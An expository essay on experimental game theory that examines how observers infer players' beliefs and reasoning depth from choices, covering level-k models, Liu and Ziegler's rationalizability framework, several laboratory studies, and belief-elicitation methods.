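We can predict what Ann and Dora will do without knowing which description is right, but we need to know that to judge whether they are right about Bob. If he turns out to hunt stag 80 percent of the time, Ann's belief was accurate and Dora's was badly mistaken, although they made the same choice every day.

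The observer can rule out Dora only by assuming that a kilo of meat is worth the same whatever Bob does. That assumption is reasonable for many goods but less safe for games in general, because how people feel about their own results often depends on what the other person does.

### What an observer needs to recover the belief

If the observer knows Ann's values, he can find p by giving her many choices instead of one. Suppose she values each kilo equally. He asks whether she would hunt stag or a hare of h kilos, for h = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 3.5. She chooses Stag as long as 4p is greater than h. If she chooses Stag at 3 and Hare at 3.5, then 4p lies between 3 and 3.5, so p lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Smaller steps would narrow the range further, and the exact value of h at which she switches, divided by 4, is p. To give her a reason to answer each question truthfully, he can pick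 one of the offers at random and make her choice for that offer count.

The observer must change the value of the hare, h, for Ann alone and without Bob finding out, because otherwise her belief may change along with the offer. Suppose h is the same for both hunters, and Ann is a level-2 player with a random anchor. She predicts that a level-1 Bob, who expects a payoff of 2 from Stag, will hunt stag when h is below 2 and hare when h is above 2, so she does the same. The observer sees her switch at 2 and concludes that p, the probability she assigns to Bob hunting stag, is 0.5. In fact, her p was 1 for every offer below 2 and 0 for every offer above it.

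Graded choices also help when Ann makes mistakes. Suppose she follows the logit rule with λ = 1. A single choice of Hare is then weak evidence about her belief, because she would make it 73 percent of the time if her p were 0.5 and 45 percent of the time if her p were 0.8. An observer who thought these two values equally likely beforehand should now put only 62 percent on 0.5. If he repeats the offers many times, however, he finds that an Ann with p = 0.8 hunts stag 73 percent of the time when h is 2.2, 50 percent when it is 3.2, and 27 percent when it is 4.2. He can then infer p from the value of h at which she chooses each action half the time, and λ from how quickly her choices change around that value, which he could not do from a single choice.

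If the observer doesn't know Ann's values, her switching point can mislead him. With square-root values and p = 0.8, she switches at 2.56 kilos, and he infers a p of 0.64. He can avoid this by replacing the hare with a lottery that pays 4 kilos with a known probability q and nothing otherwise. Since Stag also brings either 4 kilos or nothing, she is indifferent when q equals p, however she values the meat. This works only if she treats known odds and her own guesses about Bob alike. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would accept the lottery at a lower q, and would seem to trust Bob less than she does.

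Even the lottery doesn't reveal Dora's belief. The prize is worth 8 to her if Bob hunts stag and 4/3 if he doesn't, so a lottery win is worth 4 to her on average, and she is indifferent at q = 0.8. The observer therefore infers that her belief is 0.8, when it is 0.4. To detect the difference, he would need a situation where he already knew her belief. He could replace Bob with a machine that visibly hunts stag with some fixed probability, and see which probability makes her indifferent between Stag and Hare. For Ann it is 75 percent, and for Dora it is 33 percent. But this test assumes that Dora's values depend on the machine's choice as they do on Bob's. The observer can't find her beliefs without knowing something about her values, or the reverse, so at some point he has to assume something about one of them.

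Ann's belief is harder to determine when Bob has more possible actions. If he had three instead of two, her belief would contain two independent numbers, and one switching point would give only one equation relating them.

### Levels as private types

In a level-k model, the observer may also want to know how Ann arrived at her belief. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, point out that "level k" can mean two things. A level-2 player might be unable to take more than two steps of reasoning. Or she might be able to go on indefinitely but believe that her opponent takes at most one step, in which case she has no reason to continue. Their framework keeps the two apart as follows:

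1. Take an ordinary game and give each player a private type, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At this stage the number is a label, and implies nothing about how clever the player is.
2. Let type 0 receive the same payoff whatever happens, so that any choice is rational for her, including a random one. The other types have the game's original payoffs.
3. Define a belief as a probability distribution over the opponent's type and action together.
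4. Restrict beliefs in two ways. Each player expects a type-0 opponent to behave as the anchor describes, and considers possible only types below her own.
5. Delete actions in rounds. In each round, a type loses any action that is not a best response to some permitted belief about what the opponent's types can still do.

The number of rounds is the order of reasoning. At order 1, a player best responds to some permitted belief. At order 2, she also believes that her opponent does so, and at order 3, she believes that her opponent believes that she does so. Liu and Ziegler call an action downward rationalizable if it survives every round.

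The stag hunt with a random anchor shows how type and order differ:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| **Type 2** | Stag or Hare | Hare | Hare |
| **Type 3** | Stag or Hare | Stag or Hare | Hare |

A type-2 Ann thinks that Bob is type 0 or type 1. At order 1, she hasn't considered that a type-1 Bob will best respond, so she may expect him to do anything. At order 2, she works out that a type-1 Bob will hunt hare. Her p can then be at most 0.5, the value for a type-0 Bob, so she hunts hare too.

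An observer can't tell from Ann's action exactly how highly she thinks of Bob or how far she has thought through what he will do. If he sees her hunt hare, she could belong in any cell of this table. If he sees her hunt stag, she might be type 2 and reasoning at order 1, or type 3 and reasoning at order 2.

Reasoning beyond order k makes no difference to a type-k player. All the players in this model can reason without limit, but a type-2 player behaves as if she stopped after two steps, because she believes that none of her opponents goes that far. Liu and Ziegler present this as a formal version of the view, defended by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri in a 2013 survey, that people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to stop there. Liu had already proved a related result for the cognitive hierarchy model in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*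 (2024). In almost all games, players with an infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs choose exactly as that model predicts, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether they have such a chain.

### What can an experimenter learn without knowing the anchor?

The table above assumes a random anchor. An experimenter who doesn't know the anchor has to allow for all of them in her predictions. Liu and Ziegler's Theorem 1 shows that, across all anchors, the downward rationalizable actions for every type from 1 up are exactly the justifiable actions, those that are a best response to at least one belief.

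If the anchor can be any belief, the model can predict every justifiable action and no others. For any justifiable action, we can set the anchor to a belief that justifies it. A type-1 player must then hold this belief, so she can choose the action. Every higher type can think that her opponent is type 0, so she can hold the same belief and choose the same action. Conversely, the model predicts only actions that are best responses to some belief, so every action it predicts is justifiable.

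Liu and Ziegler have an example that shows how permissive this is. Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Right always gives Bob 0, and he could get at least 1 by choosing something else. Down is a best response for Ann only if she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that he chooses Right. She could still choose Down after considering Bob's interests. Suppose that the anchor has Bob choosing Right. A type-1 Ann then chooses Down, and a type-10 Ann may do so too, because she may think that this particular Bob is type 0 and has nothing at stake. An experimenter who sees Down can't tell whether Ann is type 1 or type 10.

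If the experimenter does not specify the anchor, only an action that is never a best response could contradict the model. Such an action would show that the subject was not maximising her expected payoff, or that the experimenter was wrong about her payoffs. It would not show that the subject had a low level.

The theorem lets us choose the anchor after seeing the action, which makes the first half of the proof almost automatic. It also lets each player believe in any mixture of lower types. How discouraging the result is depends on these two freedoms. The classic level-k model removes the second by making a level-2 Ann certain that Bob is at level 1. A level-1 Bob best responds, so he never chooses Right, and no anchor can make a level-2 Ann choose Down. Schipper and Zhou prove the general rule that a level-k action always survives k rounds of deletion. In the classic model, Down would therefore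 show that Ann is at level 1. Up would show much less, because Ann chooses it at level 4 or above whatever the anchor, and also at level 1 if her anchor has Bob choosing Left.

The classic model can exclude actions that survive the rounds of deletion. In another of Liu and Ziegler's games, one of Bob's actions is a best response only if he thinks that Ann is equally likely to choose Up or Middle and certain not to choose Down. An observer who sees this action learns Bob's belief exactly, provided that Bob makes no mistakes. The inference is fragile, because at that belief his other two actions are just as good. The action survives two rounds of deletion, but a level-2 Bob can't choose it under any anchor. He would need to predict a level-1 Ann who was undecided between Up and Middle, and Down is better for her whenever those two are equally good.

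A fixed anchor still leaves the experimenter free to choose how many people are at each level. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate this with a game where two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they choose the same action. Otherwise the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. With a random anchor, level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B. If 37 percent of subjects choose A, the experimenter can say that 37 percent are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, and she could have explained any other percentage the same way. If she commits to a Poisson distribution of levels, the model predicts that between 50 and 62.5 percent will choose A, so a result of 37 percent counts against it.

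In the June and July 2025 versions of their paper, Liu and Ziegler wrote that their theorem "essentially offers an impossibility result for experimentalists". In the October 2025 version, the same statement appears as Proposition 3, and they call it technically simple and treat it as a benchmark. This more modest presentation seems right because the result depends on leaving the anchor open. The new Theorem 1 states that, in the classic model, a type-k player who reasons to order k or beyond chooses the classic level-k actions, while one who reasons only to some lower order n may choose anything that survives n rounds of deletion.

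Their advice to experimenters has changed as well. In June 2025 they suggested treating estimated levels as beliefs about how far opponents reason. In the abstract of their April 2026 revision, they argue instead that a distribution of levels conflates such beliefs with the player's own depth of reasoning. The stag hunt table supports the later position. Even with the anchor fixed and no mistakes, two Anns who both hunt stag could differ in type, order of reasoning, or both.

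A similar difficulty remains when the anchors, or players' starting assumptions, are restricted in advance. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) develops a theory of players who underestimate how far other people's actions depend on their private information, and compares it with level-k models. It considers only "coarse" anchors, a class that includes the usual random one. A population of only level-1 players, each with her own coarse anchor, can produce any combination of strategies that survives unlimited rounds of reasoning in the paper's theory. An observer might easily mistake differences in the players' starting assumptions for depth of thought.

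An experimenter can also ask players for their beliefs and use these alongside their choices. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses both to define levels for games that the same people play many times. A level-2 player must hold a belief close to one that puts all probability on level-1 strategies, and must choose a strategy close to a best response to her own belief. A number between 0 and 1 sets how close they must be. Someone who chooses a typical level-2 strategy because she expects her opponent to play something quite different from level 1 is therefore not a level-2 player.

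## Does playing at level k show that a person reasons at level k?

A single level-2 choice can't show whether the player was unable to reason further or expected her opponent to stop at level 1.

The 11–20 game shows why a person's choice may not reveal how far she can reason. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets another 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets another 10. Someone who ignores her opponent names 20 because it guarantees the most tokens. A level-1 player therefore names 19, a level-2 player names 18, and so on down to 11. Suppose Ann names 18. She may have reasoned all the way to 11, decided that Bob wouldn't, and guessed that he would name 19. Or she may have been unable to reason past 18.

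Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, give each player a capacity and a level. Her capacity is the most steps of reasoning she can take in a given game, and her level is the number she uses against a given opponent, which can be lower than her capacity but not higher. Players with capacities of 2, 3 and 4 may therefore all play at level 2, and Liu and Ziegler proved that a player who can reason without limit may do so too. To learn about a player's capacity, an experimenter has to change what the player understands or what she can expect of her opponent, and see whether her choice changes.

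### Letting the opponent see the other moves

In a ring game, Ann's payoff depends on her own action and Bob's, Bob's on his own and Carol's, and Carol's on her own and Ann's. Carol has one action that is best whatever Ann does. Choosing correctly therefore takes one step of reasoning in Carol's position, two in Bob's and three in Ann's. Each subject plays in every position. A subject who chooses correctly as Carol and Bob, but not as Ann, is at level 2.

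She may have made her mistake as Ann either because she failed to trace the problem back to Carol or because she doubted that Bob would. Jin (2021), in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, separated these causes by changing the order of play. In the sequential version, Ann and Carol move first and Bob sees their actions before he moves, so Ann no longer has to wonder whether Bob can predict Carol's action. She still has to work out what Carol will do, how Bob will respond, and what her own best action is. Jin classes a level-2 subject as ability-bounded if she fails again in this version, and as belief-driven if she succeeds.

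The experiment used rings of four players with three actions each, so it could test level-3 subjects too. The games came in pairs that differed only in the labels on the last player's actions, and swapping these labels changes the correct action in all four positions. A subject who never thinks about the last player's problem has no reason to choose differently in the two games, so the pairs help distinguish reasoning from lucky guesses.

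Jin's 2018 working paper reports that 184 people took part, of whom 179 provided enough data to analyse. In the simultaneous games, 50 of them played at level 2 and 39 at level 3. The sequential games then divided them as follows:

| | Ability-bounded | Belief-driven | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 2** | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| **Level 3** | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The two explanations seem about equally common. Jin says that more than half of these subjects had reached their limit, and more than half did fail the extra step in the sequential games. But the table lists only 41 of the 89 as ability-bounded, which is 46 percent, or 53 percent without the 12 unclear cases.

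The subjects also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions to which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Among level-2 subjects, the belief-driven ones did much better than the ability-bounded ones, which supports the distinction between the two groups. Among subjects who played at level 3 or higher, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

Jin qualifies the term "ability" because a subject may be able to work out how Bob will respond to an action he has seen, but not what Bob expects Carol to do when he hasn't seen her action. This subject would pass the sequential test and count as belief-driven, even though she has difficulty thinking about other people's beliefs. More people may therefore have this limit than the table shows.

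### Teaching players the game

In *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) changed what the players understood. In their tutorial method, Ann plays the 11–20 game, then has a lesson on how the chain of best responses leads two perfectly sophisticated players to 11. The lesson contains no information about how people actually play. Ann then plays again, against someone who hasn't had the lesson. If she named 18 the first time because she expected Bob to name 19, she has no reason to change. If she named 18 because she could reason no further, she may now name a lower number.

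Alaoui and Penta's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study, describes two experiments at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In one of them, 120 students played under labels that hinted at how sophisticated they were. Half of them had the label "math and sciences" or "humanities", and the other half had "high" or "low", according to their score on a test. The choices showed that everyone regarded the "math and sciences" and "high" students as the stronger players. Eighty of the students had the lesson, and it changed the numbers they named by these amounts on average:

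| Player | Opponent | Change after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger label | Stronger label | −0.71 |
| Stronger label | Weaker label | not significant |
| Weaker label | Weaker label | −0.85 |
| Weaker label | Stronger label | −1.92 |

Each reduction of one in the number a player names means playing one level higher, so the lesson raised the weaker players by almost two levels when they faced stronger ones. They had apparently wanted to go further but had not known how. The stronger players hardly changed their choices against weaker opponents, which suggests that they had already gone as far as they thought useful. In the other experiment, 60 students played without labels, and the lesson made no significant difference. Alaoui and Penta conclude that these students' choices depended mainly on what they expected of their opponents.

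The averages show that some players had reached their limit, but not how many. They support this conclusion only if the lesson didn't change Ann's opinion of Bob. It may have, because someone who has just found the chain easy to follow might suppose that other people find it easy too.

The replacement method tests whether people think further when more is at stake. The experimenters raised Ann's bonus for naming one less than Bob from 20 tokens to 80. If Bob knew, he might expect her to think harder, and she might then expect him to think harder too. So Ann played against a number that Bob had already chosen in a game where both he and his opponent had the small bonus. In the experiment without labels, students named lower numbers when only their own bonus rose, though the result was borderline (p = 0.054). When their opponents' bonus rose too, their numbers fell by another 0.55 on average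 (p = 0.023). Alaoui and Penta take this as evidence that the students thought further and expected better-paid opponents to do so too.

The conclusion that a bigger bonus makes Ann think further depends on her belief being a single predicted action. If she is certain that Bob will name 20, her best response is 19 for either bonus. But suppose she thinks there is a 48 percent chance that he will name 20 and a 52 percent chance that he will name 18. Her average payoffs are then:

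| | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann names 19** | 19 + 0.48 × 20 = 28.6 | 19 + 0.48 × 80 = 57.4 |
| **Ann names 17** | 17 + 0.52 × 20 = 27.4 | 17 + 0.52 × 80 = 58.6 |

She switches from 19 to 17 when the bonus rises. An observer would say she had gone from level 1 to level 3, but her belief has not changed and she has not thought any further.

### Opponents who may reason further

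Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models do not allow for a player who thinks her opponent is cleverer than she is. Such a player may be sure that her opponent has a good reason for whatever he does and still have no idea what he will do.

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed two games to look for people like this. In the first, which we can call the predictable game, one of the opponent's actions is always best for him. A player who thinks her opponent is rational knows what he will do and can count on $12. In the second, the open game, the opponent has four actions, and each is a best response to some belief. A player at level 2 or above who thinks her opponent is rational expects him to choose one of only two actions, because those are the ones that lower levels choose. Against these two, she can expect more than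 $12. A player who can't tell what a clever opponent will do might value the open game much less. If she thinks all four of his actions are equally likely, her best choice earns $9 on average.

So a player who reasons in levels should prefer the open game, while someone who trusts her opponent's rationality but can't follow his reasoning may prefer the predictable one. In the main experiment, held at the University of Toronto in April 2020, 235 students chose an action in each game. They then said, for each of a list of sure payments from $8 to $14, whether they would rather have the money or play.

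Halevy and colleagues analysed 343 choices by players who had responded correctly to the opponent's best action in the predictable game. In 55.1 percent of them, the player valued the predictable game at least as highly as the open one, which the level-k model rules out. In the 197 cases where the player's valuation showed that she was confident of her opponent's rationality, the figure was 63.5 percent. Some people may prefer small games, so the students also valued two other games of the same size as the predictable one. After excluding students who seemed to have this preference, about half of the choices still contradicted the model.

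It is less clear that these players thought their opponents were cleverer than themselves. Each student played against both an undergraduate and a PhD student in economics, and a player worried about a cleverer opponent would presumably worry more about the PhD student. Of the 144 students whose choices allowed the comparison, 57 departed from the model against both opponents, 18 only against the PhD student, and 23 only against the undergraduate. Many of these students evidently held beliefs that the level-k model can't represent, but the experiment does not show why.

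### Does a person's level carry over to other games?

If a person's level measured a general ability, someone with a high level in one game should have a fairly high level in others. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University, who played ten games of two kinds without feedback between games.

Four of the ten games were undercutting games. In the simplest, each player names a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the opponent by naming 4 when the opponent names a higher number, or by naming exactly one less than the opponent when the opponent names 4 or lower. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player names 4, a level-2 player 3 and a level-3 player 2. The other six were two-person guessing games. Each player has her own range of permitted guesses and her own multiplier, and she earns more the closer her guess is to her multiplier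 times the other player's guess.

Georganas and colleagues then compared how often a person had the same estimated level twice with how often this would happen if levels were random:

| Comparison | Same level | Expected if random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, and 39 percent had the same level in all four. But their levels in the undercutting games were not significantly correlated with their levels in the guessing games. The ranking of students did not carry over either. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was about as likely as Ann to have the higher level in the guessing games. Tests of intelligence and memory generally did not predict levels in either kind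 of game.

Students' levels barely persisted from one guessing game to another, which makes the lack of correlation between the two kinds of game less surprising. If most of the variation in those levels is noise, they can't correlate strongly with anything. Perhaps many students were not reasoning in levels in the guessing games at all. When the experimenters changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did, very few students chose those guesses.

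Only 14 percent of the guesses matched the exact prediction for any level from 1 to 3 or for Nash equilibrium. In an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with the same kind of game, 49 percent did. Their subjects had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation led some of them to think in levels. If so, the experiment's own procedure caused some of the reasoning inferred from its results.

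They also point out that the usual statistics are biased toward level 1. A level-1 player thinks her opponent could do anything, so a slightly wrong guess lowers her average payoff only a little, and the method counts a wide range of guesses as level 1. Even if everyone guessed at random, the method would tend to find that level 1 was the most common type.

### Asking for beliefs as well as strategies

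All of these experiments infer beliefs from other behaviour. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha asked people for their beliefs as well. Their 394 participants, all students at Purdue University, each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new random partner for each game. In every round, players who both cooperated got R each, and players who both defected got 25 each. If only one defected, he got 50 and the other got 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, depending on the student's group. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

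The students did not decide round by round. At the start of each game, they picked one of ten strategies, and then watched it play out on a screen. The options were:

- Always Defect, Always Cooperate, or a random choice in every round
- Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, or a more lenient version that does not react to a first defection
- Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, or versions that punish each defection twice or wait for two defections
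- two strategies that defect in the first round and then follow Grim or Tit-for-Tat

In the first and last games, each student also estimated what percentage of players had picked each strategy, and more accurate estimates earned more money. In the first game, students didn't know they would be asked this until after they had picked their own strategies, so the question could not have influenced their choices.

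Always Defect shows why the stated beliefs matter. A level-0 player picks each of the ten strategies with equal probability. Over an average game of four rounds, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat do as follows against three of them:

| Opponent's strategy | Always Defect | Tit-for-Tat, R = 32 | Tit-for-Tat, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 200 | 128 | 192 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 125 | 128 | 192 |
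| Always Defect | 100 | 87 | 87 |

When R is 32, Always Defect gains a lot from a player who always cooperates and loses only 3 against Tit-for-Tat. It is the best response to a random mixture of the ten strategies, so a level-1 student picks it. A level-2 student expects others to pick Always Defect and also picks it, because no other strategy does better against it. The two students make the same choice, although the level-1 student expects the random mixture and the level-2 student expects only Always Defect. When R is 48, Always Defect loses much more against Tit-for-Tat, and the best response to the random mixture is the lenient version of Grim.

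Gill and Rosokha give examples from the group where R was 32. One student picked Always Defect and was certain that everyone else would too, so the researchers class her as level 2. Another also picked Always Defect, but expected half of the others to pick it and half to pick the version of Tit-for-Tat that punishes twice. Her belief is far from the level-1 belief and from any level-2 belief, so the researchers class her as neither.

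### How much error to allow

Few people state exactly the belief that a level requires, so Gill and Rosokha allow some error. They measure it by lost payoff, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Suppose the best response to Ann's stated belief has an expected payoff of 0.8, and the strategy she picked has 0.72. She has given up a tenth of the expected payoff available to her, so her choice is at a distance of 0.1. The distance for her belief is the share of the payment for accuracy she would lose by stating it if the level's belief were correct. Ann fits a level if neither distance is greater than the error tolerance.

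The tolerance also determines which strategies a level-2 player may expect from others. At a tolerance of 0, she can expect only exact best responses to the random mixture. At 0.1, she can expect any combination of strategies that earn at least 90 percent as much as the best one.

With a tolerance near 0, almost nobody fits either level. As the tolerance rises, more people fit one level, but eventually many of them fit both. Gill and Rosokha choose the value that places the largest number of people in exactly one level, which was 0.113 for the first game and 0.118 for the last. This is the result:

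| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

In the first game, the largest group is students whose choices and beliefs together don't identify their level. Gill and Rosokha also assign these students levels, by lowering the tolerance for each student until her belief fits only one level. That gives 41.6 percent at level 1 and 27.7 percent at level 2 in the first game, and 28.9 and 37.1 percent in the last. In the last game, level 2 is more common than level 1 both before and after this step, but in the first game it is more common only before.

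Ability seems to matter. Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of completing visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 (p = 0.002). Experience mattered more, since students were 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

The students' ability can't have changed much over the 25 games, but they had seen a lot of other people's play. A student who kept meeting defectors could come to expect Always Defect just by remembering those games, without asking what a level-1 player would do. In earlier work on the same data, Gill and Rosokha found that meeting a cooperative partner made students more optimistic about others. Some of the apparent rise from level 1 to level 2 may therefore be ordinary learning.

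Even in the first game, a stated belief shows what a student expected but not how she arrived at it. The model requires a level 1 player to give each strategy 10 percent, but that is also a natural answer from someone who has no idea what others will do. The student who picked Always Defect and was certain that others would too was in a Nash equilibrium, because each player's Always Defect is a best response to the other's. She might have reached it by two steps of reasoning, by twenty, or by thinking about equilibrium from the start. Her belief rules out level 1, but when R is 32 the model predicts the same choice and belief for every higher level.

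### Level-k as an "as if" model

Economists who use level-k models can reply that their models don't need to describe anyone's thoughts. The equations for a ball's flight predict where a fielder will run to catch it, even if she has never seen them. Similarly, a level-k model might predict the choices of people who never think about what others think.

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri's 2013 survey of this research offers some support for that view. In passages that Gill and Rosokha quote, the survey treats the level-0 player as only a level-1 player's model of other people, and allows for errors at level 1 and above. Such a model can be useful even if none of its types describes a person exactly. But the survey also says that level-k rules "anchor beliefs in an instinctive reaction to the game", which sounds like a claim about how people think.

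The better argument for the "as if" view is that the models have often worked. Liu and Ziegler mention two patterns that level-k models capture and standard equilibrium analysis misses. One is the winner's curse, where the winning bidder in an auction pays too much because she didn't consider that the others thought the item was worth less. The other is exaggeration in experiments where one player sends another a message at no cost. Georganas and colleagues are sceptical about individual levels, but they accept that the model often describes the distribution of a whole group's choices well, at least after the fact.

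This defence justifies using the model to forecast how a group will choose in games similar to those where it has already worked, provided the forecaster fixes the anchor and the distribution of levels in advance. It does not cover every new game, because the distribution can differ widely between games. In the guessing games, the estimated share of level-0 players ranged from under 1 percent in one game to 43 percent in another. The defence also does not justify treating a person's level as a measure of her intelligence, a record of what she believed, or a guide to what she will do in a different kind of game.

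A level-k model that fits people's choices may also fail to predict what they will do when they learn something new. Suppose two groups all name 18 in the 11–20 game. Everyone in the first group could reason further but expects opponents to name 19, while nobody in the second can reason past 18. The model fits both groups equally well. If we truthfully tell them that their opponents will name 16, and they believe us, both groups should name 15, because responding to a known number takes only one step. If we say only that their opponents are experts, the first group may go lower, but the second can't. If we instead teach both groups the chain of best responses without saying anything about their opponents, the second group may change its choice, but the first has no reason to.

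Level-k models attribute overbidding in auctions to bidders' mistaken beliefs about how others bid. Georganas and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivanov and others that had people bid against their own earlier strategies and found overbidding that such mistakes could not explain. An auctioneer who only wants to forecast bids might still use the model, but correcting bidders' beliefs about each other may not be enough to stop them from overpaying.

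## Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Suppose Ann says there is a 60 percent chance that Bob will hunt the stag, and then hunts the stag herself. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, she should do this only if she is at least 75 percent sure that Bob will too. Perhaps 60 percent was not the belief she acted on, or she values the outcomes differently from the payoff table, or she chose badly. Many experiments have looked for such mismatches by asking subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices, as Gill and Rosokha's did. In most of them, subjects fail to best respond to their stated beliefs between a quarter and a half of the time.

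### How experimenters pay for beliefs

Subjects have little reason to think hard about a probability if nothing depends on their answer, so experimenters usually pay for accuracy. The most common method is the quadratic scoring rule, which Brier devised in 1950 to encourage weather forecasters to give their honest opinions. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, give a version for two possible events. If Ann reports a probability r that Bob will hunt the stag, she receives:

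- 1 − (1 − r)² if he hunts the stag
- 1 − r² if he hunts the hare

Suppose she really believes that the probability is 0.8. Her possible reports then have these payments:

| Ann's report | Payment if Bob hunts stag | Payment if Bob hunts hare | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

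The honest report has the highest expected payment. If her belief is p, reporting r instead costs her an average of (r − p)² times the maximum payment, so she has little incentive to avoid small misreports. If the maximum is $10, a report 10 percentage points from her belief costs her 10 cents on average.

The rule also assumes that Ann cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she will move her report towards 0.5, where she gets the same amount whatever Bob does. For example, if her true belief is 0.8 and her utility is the square root of her payment, her best report is about 0.74. If she then hunted the stag, an experimenter would record a mismatch between her report and her choice, although her true belief justified the choice.

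Newer methods avoid this problem by rewarding people with chances to win a fixed prize. In Hossain and Okui's version, if Ann reports her true belief of 0.8, she has a 96 percent chance of the prize if Bob hunts the stag and a 36 percent chance if he doesn't. However she feels about risk, she wants the highest overall chance of winning, so she should report truthfully. In another version, described by Karni, Ann names a percentage and the experimenter draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than hers, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of the prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if Bob hunts the stag. If she believes 80 but names 70, and the experimenter draws 75, she gets a 75 percent chance instead of what she considers an 80 percent chance.

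Paying people for both their choices and their stated beliefs can also give them a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Ann hunts the stag, she does badly when Bob deserts her. She can insure herself by understating the probability that he will hunt with her, because her report then pays more if he deserts. Experimenters can prevent this hedging by paying for a choice in one round and a belief in another, or reduce it by keeping the payment for beliefs small.

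### How often do choices match stated beliefs?

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 two-person games with three actions each and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, a subject's action was not a best response to her stated belief in nearly half of the games. The mismatch remained in a statistical model that allowed for random error in both the actions and the stated beliefs.

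The subjects' stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. In the 11–20 game, this would be like choosing 19, as a level-1 player would, but stating the level-2 belief that the opponent will probably choose 19 too. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that subjects paid more attention to their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

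Other experimenters found more consistency. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had subjects play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Their subjects best responded to their stated beliefs 75 percent of the time. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Rey-Biel found a rate of 73 percent in ten constant-sum games, where the two players always divide the same total.

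These rates aren't directly comparable, because someone who chooses at random will be right half the time with two actions but only a third of the time with three. Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, collected best-response rates from several experiments, including one by Manski and Neri that found the highest rate. The last column below compares each rate with random choice, so that 0 means no better than random and 100 means perfect:

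| Experiment | Actions | Best responses | If random | Position between random and perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28 |
| The same, beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 33% | 39 |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50 |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54 |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% | 48 |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78 |

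On this scale, Nyarko and Schotter's subjects were no more consistent than Rey-Biel's. Playing the same game many times and seeing the results might have helped Nyarko and Schotter's subjects, but this may not matter much, because Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, found very similar rates of consistency in similar games without feedback.

Rey-Biel chose constant-sum games because a player can't increase the total payoff, and can help her opponent only by giving up the same amount herself. A subject's concern for efficiency or fairness should therefore have little effect on her choices. He also made the task easier in several ways:

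- He used mostly single-digit payoffs, in pounds, so that subjects didn't have to convert points into money.
- He asked how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had asked for the probabilities of a single opponent's actions.
- He paid up to £11 for a choice but at most £2 for a belief, which left little reason to use the belief as insurance.

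The constant sum seems to explain only a small part of the difference, since his subjects did almost as well in other games. The structure of the games may have mattered more. In eight of the ten constant-sum games, a player could find the equilibrium by repeatedly deleting actions that were worse than another action whatever the opponent did. The best-response rate averaged 78 percent in those eight games, but only 55 and 47.5 percent in the other two. So even with simple numbers and a clearer question, consistency could fall to about the level that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found.

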